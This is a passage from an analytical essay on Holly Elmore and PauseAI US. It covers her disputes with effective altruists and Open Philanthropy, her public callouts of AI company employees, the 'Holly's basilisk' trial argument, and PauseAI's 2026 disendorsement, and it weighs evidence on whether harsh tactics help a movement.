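In 2022, when EAs were starting to run for office, she worried about the opposite danger and proposed separating "discourse", which should stay free of politics, from "interventions" such as campaigns. She also wondered whether people working on campaigns should recuse themselves from debates about the community, a rule that would have excluded most of what she has written since.

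The point about soldiers is right but incomplete. A correct prediction of disaster saves nobody unless someone acts on it, but soldiers also need an accurate picture of the situation. The 2024 OpenAI flyer that Samin criticized went wrong because nobody considered what a stranger would conclude from it. Checking a claim before repeating it is useful to a campaigner, even if some people use "good epistemics" to exclude outsiders.

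### Did effective altruism reject the pause?

Forum votes offer one test. Readers raise or lower a post's score, and votes from established users count for more.

| What Elmore posted | Date | Score | Highest-scoring reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working at AI companies corrupts people | April 2025 | +2 | +52, disagreeing |
| EA has a "courage problem" | June 2025 | +39 | +42, agreeing |
| EAs would not have been abolitionists | December 2025 | −23 | +48, disagreeing |

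The April post scored low because readers were split, not because they ignored it. When a commenter later checked, about 60 votes had added up to +3. The same commenter found that Elmore's posts on AI had done well on average over about two years, and that two of her comments attacking EA's closeness to AI companies had scores of +51 and +39.

*EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists* (Elmore, 2025), posted in December, was the worst received. It imagines a forum member in 1858 whose uncle owns slaves and who resents being lumped in with slaveholders. Jesse Gainsburg, who is willing to compare factory farming to slavery, objected that slavery involved suffering that had actually happened, whereas catastrophe from AI is uncertain. Ben West pointed to a real society in New York that worked for gradual emancipation although more than half its members owned slaves. Elmore said this resembled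 the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, and that neither cause should depend on the goodwill of the guilty parties.

Sharpness alone cannot explain these scores, because the June post was sharp too. It accused many readers of caring more about belonging to a tech elite than about the fate of the world. But it described a pressure that people like Kokotajlo recognized from their own lives, while the December post invited readers to see themselves as apologists for slavery.

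Other numbers are also evidence against a general rejection. PauseAI US ranked well in the forum's 2024 donation election and narrowly missed a share of the prize money, though some readers of the discussion gave to it directly. A commenter on Elmore's farewell post, in which she dismissed EA as part of the enemy, cited a survey of forum users. Of those surveyed, 13 percent wanted nobody ever to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most mental work), 26 percent wanted some form of pause now, and 21 percent wanted one if a particular event or threshold occurred. Only 5 percent wanted to speed up, and only in a safe American laboratory. Forum users are not a random sample of EAs, but these results suggest that most EAs are not accelerationists.

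Elmore accepts much of this. In the comments under her donation appeal, she wrote that younger and less involved members like the idea of a pause about as much as the public does, and that her quarrel is with the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area. Another defender of the farewell post thought it was aimed at people who expect the companies to endanger everyone but stay friendly with them. This narrower charge is more plausible, and a survey of forum users cannot refute it. But Elmore's posts usually address all their readers as "you". When readers objected that her description didn't fit them, *You can just leave EA* told them to drop the label, arguing that people who benefit from a shared name should also accept responsibility for what the movement's leaders do.

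Her tone has strained relations with people sympathetic to her work. One reader who had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier essays, told her that writing off people like him was a mistake. When a commenter on the donation appeal questioned whether antagonism brings in supporters, Elmore accused him of "threatening not to care" about the problem. He had worked with her own lobbyist, De Simone, on a project in favour of grassroots outreach to Congress. Elmore thinks people should join because they believe in the work, "not bc I was nice to them". That is a fair standard for readers, since rudeness doesn't make an argument less sound, but it is a risky way to recruit. One reader thought her anger attracts EAs who are tired of the movement's manners, but no one has measured whether it attracts more people than it drives away.

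### The quarrel with Open Philanthropy

Elmore's most serious allegation is that Open Philanthropy refused to consider a pause because it was serving Anthropic's interests, and that it lied to her about its reasons. At Rethink Priorities, she had learned to suggest that the funder look into a new cause area before she asked it for a grant. She told Shapira that she did this in 2023 and got answers that made no sense, even though the organization paid for quick studies of many "bizarre causes". She doesn't say in either of her accounts what the answers were, so readers cannot judge whether they made sense.

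The rest of her case is circumstantial. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's first chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. Elmore says she later learned that people at Open Philanthropy privately call Anthropic "our player". She also says that Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research mostly train people who go on to work for AI companies.

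These ties are a real conflict of interest, but they do not establish why a funder rejected Elmore. It might have turned her down because it doubted that protest works, or because she had never raised money before. Elmore herself gave a milder explanation for her rejected grant applications in June 2025, when she said that protests weren't to the taste of a funder she did not name. Some of her details are also unreliable. She told Shapira that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, gave $500 or $700 million to start Anthropic, but the company's entire first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn led that round, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund supports PauseAI US, so a financial stake in Anthropic evidently does not stop every funder from paying for a campaign against it.

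### Limits proposed by the companies

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate but argued that OpenAI's suggested measure was easy to game.

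People who defend working inside the companies can fairly say they hoped to bring about this kind of statement. But the proposal doesn't show who brought it about. By then most Americans were telling pollsters that AI was moving too fast, and Elmore has always recommended that kind of outside pressure.

Elmore told Shapira that Anthropic makes certain moves, such as talking about the option of a pause, to reassure employees who have begun to doubt the company. If she is right, employees influence what Anthropic says, but it is less clear whether they influence what it builds. The proposed limits bind no one so far, and Elmore complains that Anthropic has already dropped two sets of safety commitments once it decided that it knew better. Defenders of working inside AI companies would have much stronger evidence if a company stopped at one of these limits while a competitor kept going, and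 its employees could show that they had argued for stopping.

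## Condemning individuals by name, and the split with PauseAI

Elmore first accused a whole community of selling out to the AI companies. From late 2025 she increasingly directed the accusation at individuals, mostly in posts on X. She calls these posts callouts, meaning public moral criticism of a named person, usually for joining or defending an AI company. She lost several allies over them, and in 2026 PauseAI cited attacks on people's character when it withdrew its support from her.

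### Why Elmore does it

Elmore defended condemning individuals by name in two essays in June 2026, arguing mainly that the emergency justifies it. In the subtitle of "On callouts", she writes that hesitating to correct the people who build dangerous AI would "sell out the entire world for their comfort". In the subtitle of the second part, she says that everyone she has called out had already made "a conscious deal with the devil". A few days earlier, in the post "Real kindness", she suggested that what people call being mean is sometimes just an inability "to foot the bill for feelings that aren't about me".

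She explained to Shapira in more detail why she thinks politeness fails. If she humbly asks Anthropic employees whether they have considered that the job might be wrong, they answer that they have thought about AI safety for ten years, and then recite the company's case for building AI. She hopes an insult will get past the rehearsed answer by "hitting people in a sensitive place and making them look inside". She expects good people to care more about contributing to a disaster than about her rudeness. She also objects to giving people the benefit of the doubt about their motives, which she calls "toxic charity", because almost nobody admits to a bad motive and a rule against inferring one therefore protects everyone who has one.

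Elmore's callouts are partly for onlookers too. She wants to weaken the target's standing with their followers, and she says callouts bring PauseAI US donations and recruits. She admits that strategy does not fully explain her posts, since some were angrier than necessary.

There is little evidence so far that her theory about changing minds works. She and Shapira discussed about ten people she had criticized, and she did not describe any of them leaving a company or changing course. One of them was Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and puts the chance of catastrophe at about 70 percent. Elmore had accused him of gushing about Anthropic's products. As Shapira remembered it, Mowshowitz replied that the volume of criticism was out of proportion to his role. Elmore was disappointed that he hadn't examined himself. Her method depends on people doing that when she criticizes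 them, but people who feel attacked often defend themselves instead.

### "Sellout"

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic and published a long essay about the decision. Elmore responded with one word, "Sellout", which she says began her "call-out phase". But she had already used "traitor" that spring in an argument about Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work.

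Elmore was angry that readers congratulated Carlsmith for an essay listing the reasons against a job he then took. She thought that Carlsmith, a moral philosopher, knew better, and that hiring someone so well liked reassured other Anthropic employees about their own choices. The reaction to the word surprised her, because she had not thought it especially harsh.

The post influenced at least one person outside the quarrel. The journalist who interviewed Elmore for *The moral critic of the AI industry* describes it as a turning point in their own response to Carlsmith's move. Elmore hopes to affect onlookers this way, but a journalist who goes on to interview her is not a typical reader.

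"Sellout" makes two claims about Carlsmith. The first, that he took a job he had good reason to think was wrong, has some support in his own essay. The second is about his motive. Elmore told Shapira that working on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was simply too exciting for him to pass up, but the essay can't establish that. Shapira suggested a more constructive test, in which people in Carlsmith's position could set public conditions before joining, such as the right to state on their profiles that they work at Anthropic and that somebody should stop the company. If the employer refused, everyone would learn something about it without having to guess at the employee's motives.

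### Holly's basilisk

In her most disputed essay, "Holly's basilisk", Elmore threatens AI developers with a trial. The title plays on Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. In Elmore's version, the threat comes from other people. She imagines a disaster large enough to convince the world to stop AI development but small enough to survive, and asks what would then happen to those responsible. They might plead that they broke no law, but she answers that defendants at Nuremberg said the same, and that "crimes against humanity" became a crime only when the Allies put Nazi leaders on trial.

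When Shapira pressed Elmore on what she was proposing, she ruled out vigilante justice and said she was not advocating executions. She thought it would be just to imprison people who knowingly expose everyone to such a risk, but that a government might sensibly waive prison in return for their help making AI safe. She had no particular law in mind. She wanted employees to imagine how others would judge them after a pause, and to leave while they still could. Shapira was not persuaded that punishing people retroactively would help. He preferred to get a law passed and punish those who broke it afterwards.

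The argument resumed on LessWrong after PauseAI's statement. One commenter wrote that calling for a "Nuremberg Trial" of all AI company employees, including safety researchers, amounted to calling for violence by the state. The commenter added that it would end any cooperation between those researchers and the pause movement, such as a paper from inside a company that campaigners could show to politicians. Another commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that civilized societies use courts instead of violence. They supported criminal trials, but under existing law, and suggested that reckless endangerment might already cover building a dangerous AI system.

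That is a more conventional proposal than Elmore's. Critics pointed out that the United States Constitution forbids punishing people under laws passed after the act, and that Nuremberg is the best-known case of a court doing something close to it. Elmore embraces this part of the comparison, since her essay's central point is that "it was legal at the time" may not protect anyone. Her defenders are right that she asks for courts rather than mobs, but she does contemplate retroactive punishment, as her critics say. Several commenters would also rather leave opponents a way out, because people who expect prison if they lose have every reason to keep fighting. Elmore's idea of leniency for those who cooperate partly answers this objection, though the word "Nuremberg" conveys that leniency poorly.

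### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Goldman reported that the man accused of trying to firebomb Altman's home on 10 April 2026 was 20 years old. He had posted on PauseAI's chat server, but no evidence connects Elmore, PauseAI or PauseAI US with the attack.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", as quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Elmore told Shapira that the man never completed the steps PauseAI requires of new members, and that moderators had warned him over a remark along the lines of "this is the end". She recalled him discussing a pause there "once or twice". Reporters had counted 34 messages, so she understated the contact, although she said she was unsure of the number.

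The attack made tone a more urgent issue for PauseAI. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* acknowledged that some frightened people lose faith in democracy, and that at worst this can lead to violence. It promised to treat everyone with respect and to bring citizens, politicians and industry to the table. It also said that PauseAI avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would help the cause. Transformer instead said the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. On that view, the movement needs more organizing, and its leaders' manners matter less.

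Elmore also faced accusations that spring. She said Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher who had linked the pause movement's rhetoric to the attack, was falsely casting her as a violent revolutionary, which she said could inspire someone to hurt her. She had received frightening comments. Her fear is reasonable, and it applies equally to the people she names. Elmore would say her accusations are true and Weiss-Blatt's was false, but a reader inclined to violence will not check whether she is right.

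### PauseAI withdraws its support

Around the end of August 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, emailed supporters to say that the organization "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership", but added that it looked forward to working with volunteers in the United States. Because the two organizations are legally separate, PauseAI could not remove Elmore and could only say publicly that she did not speak for it.

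The email said that PauseAI endorses pointing out harmful actions but condemns attacks on character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI also believes that the AI safety community is starting to change its mind about a pause, and it wants to make that easy. The email said that the movement would not win by "vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table".

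PauseAI and Elmore also differ about what a movement is for. The statement of values on PauseAI's website encourages social gatherings and friendships so that members feel at home. Elmore wrote on X that it is wrong to have friends with a stake in "disempowering or destroying humanity". She also wrote that there is no right way to deliver her criticism, because people who are doing wrong do not want to hear it.

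Elmore's Substack listed no reply to the disendorsement by 20 September. Someone in the LessWrong discussion linked to her post "No, the Judean People's Front should...", whose title refers to the rival splinter groups in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. The post does not appear among those she published from 21 June to 5 September, so she seems to have written it before the split.

Money may have contributed to the break. *One year of PauseAI UK* put that group's costs at about £100,000 a year and reported that its funding from PauseAI ran only to the end of June 2026. One LessWrong commenter said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had stopped funding all advocacy, as well as anything resembling a call for violence, which it defined broadly enough to include jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. The commenter added that the fund had told PauseAI this ruled it out, and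 that big funders' anger was largely a reaction to PauseAI US. Nobody in the discussion provided the policy itself. If the account is right, PauseAI had a financial reason as well as a moral one to distance itself from Elmore. Gates warned more generally that a shortage of money can give grassroots groups a "scarcity mindset" that makes them too cautious.

Yudkowsky supported the separation and rejected the suggestion that it was petty infighting. He wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the organization's name to do it, but added that he was not endorsing every reason in the email. He and Elmore had already fallen out. By her account, he disliked her callouts of company employees, compared them to executing prisoners of war, and told her he feared what she would do with power in his movement.

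### Is it legitimate to judge character?

PauseAI's rule against judging character drew more criticism on LessWrong than its decision to split from Elmore. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence. He believed that people need to know whom they can trust before they can cooperate, and that refusing to judge this had helped the companies capture the AI safety movement. Others added that actions are the best evidence of character, so a group that condemns people's actions can hardly forbid conclusions about their character.

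Shapira defended many of Elmore's judgments, arguing that they follow from her premises. If superintelligence is likely to kill everyone soon, people who speed it up are doing something terrible, and others should be able to say so. One commenter replied that this shows the action is bad but not that the person is, because it matters whether the person knows the action is bad. Elmore answers this in her second subtitle by calling the deal "conscious", so her case depends on what each person believed.

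PauseAI has a better argument than the one from nonviolence. A commenter proposed that organizations should stick to observations, such as that Anthropic made a commitment and later dropped it, and leave judgments such as "I don't trust Sam Altman" to individuals. An organization can check observations but can't know an employee's private motives, and thousands of members may repeat whatever it says. Elmore blurs the line between individual and organization, since according to one commenter she considers her attacks to represent PauseAI US. Although its director would have to post less, an organization of three employees could easily adopt the distinction.

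### Were Elmore's judgments accurate?

Some of Elmore's callouts rest on public statements, but even these can omit important context. In April 2026 she called Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined OpenAI, a traitor who supported a "usurpation of power" by AI companies. Ball had used that phrase on a podcast, but he was choosing between that outcome and the American government "sort of taking over the world", and said that if he had to pick he would side with the West Coast. His answer is still startling, and Elmore was entitled to object to it, but her post didn't mention the alternative he was comparing it with.

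Elmore had less support for her claim that Ball had wanted to work at Anthropic and settled for OpenAI. When Shapira pointed out that she could not know this, she agreed that she was speculating and said that only Ball would know whether she was right. Speculating might be acceptable in a remark meant for Ball alone, but she posted it where thousands of people could read it. By then she had also stopped taking replies on X, which made it harder for anyone she named to correct her there.

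David Kasten, who works on AI safety, described an "ongoing pattern of harassing, psychologizing" posts by Elmore about him. She had criticized him for a post that seemed friendly to AI companies. Kasten said the post was a joke, and that she later compared him to a defender of slavery. A commenter said the post hadn't looked like a joke to them either. Elmore may therefore have honestly misread it, though the comparison to a defender of slavery is harder to excuse that way.

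Shapira also tested Elmore's consistency by using himself as an example. He praises Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, and owns shares in Google, so he asked why she had criticized Mowshowitz but not him. Elmore replied that his show does not promote new models, though she called his investments "playing with fire" and conceded that their long acquaintance might have biased her. Her distinction is defensible, but her answer suggests that whom she calls out depends partly on whom she knows, which is a criticism she makes of others in AI safety.

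### Do callouts help?

Several people in the LessWrong discussion said that Elmore had put them off. One had hesitated to join PauseAI's British group because they assumed that PauseAI endorsed her approach. Another had disliked PauseAI for perhaps a year because of things the American group did. Elmore, however, reports gaining donors and recruits. These accounts are weak evidence of the net effect, because people who comment on a quarrel are not typical of potential members, and people who joined after a callout might have joined anyway. A fair test would at least compare sign-ups and departures in the weeks after callouts with those in other weeks, but neither side has published such figures.

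When a commenter asked for evidence that harsh condemnation moves the Overton window, one defender offered only a personal observation that people do not think certain thoughts until someone else says them aloud. Another cited the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme wing changes support for its moderate wing.

Some research suggests that radical groups can increase support for moderate ones. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg report two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this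 effect. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 percent, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change was small, and a before-and-after survey cannot rule out other causes.

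Radical tactics may reduce support for the radicals themselves. In six experiments reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that participants supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme.

These results apply only loosely to Elmore. She obeys the law and damages nothing, and none of the three studies tested insults aimed at named professionals. They measured public opinion of a cause or a group, whereas her callouts are meant partly to make insiders quit. Her harshness can also make PauseAI look moderate only if people can tell it apart from PauseAI US. As long as the two share a name, people are as likely to associate PauseAI with her harshness as to see it as moderate by comparison.

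One commenter suggested that a funder offer Elmore a deal in which she would give the name "PauseAI US" to PauseAI, start an organization with a more combative name, and be about 10 percent more careful about criticizing people. The movement could then have a "good cop" and a "bad cop" without the public confusing the two.
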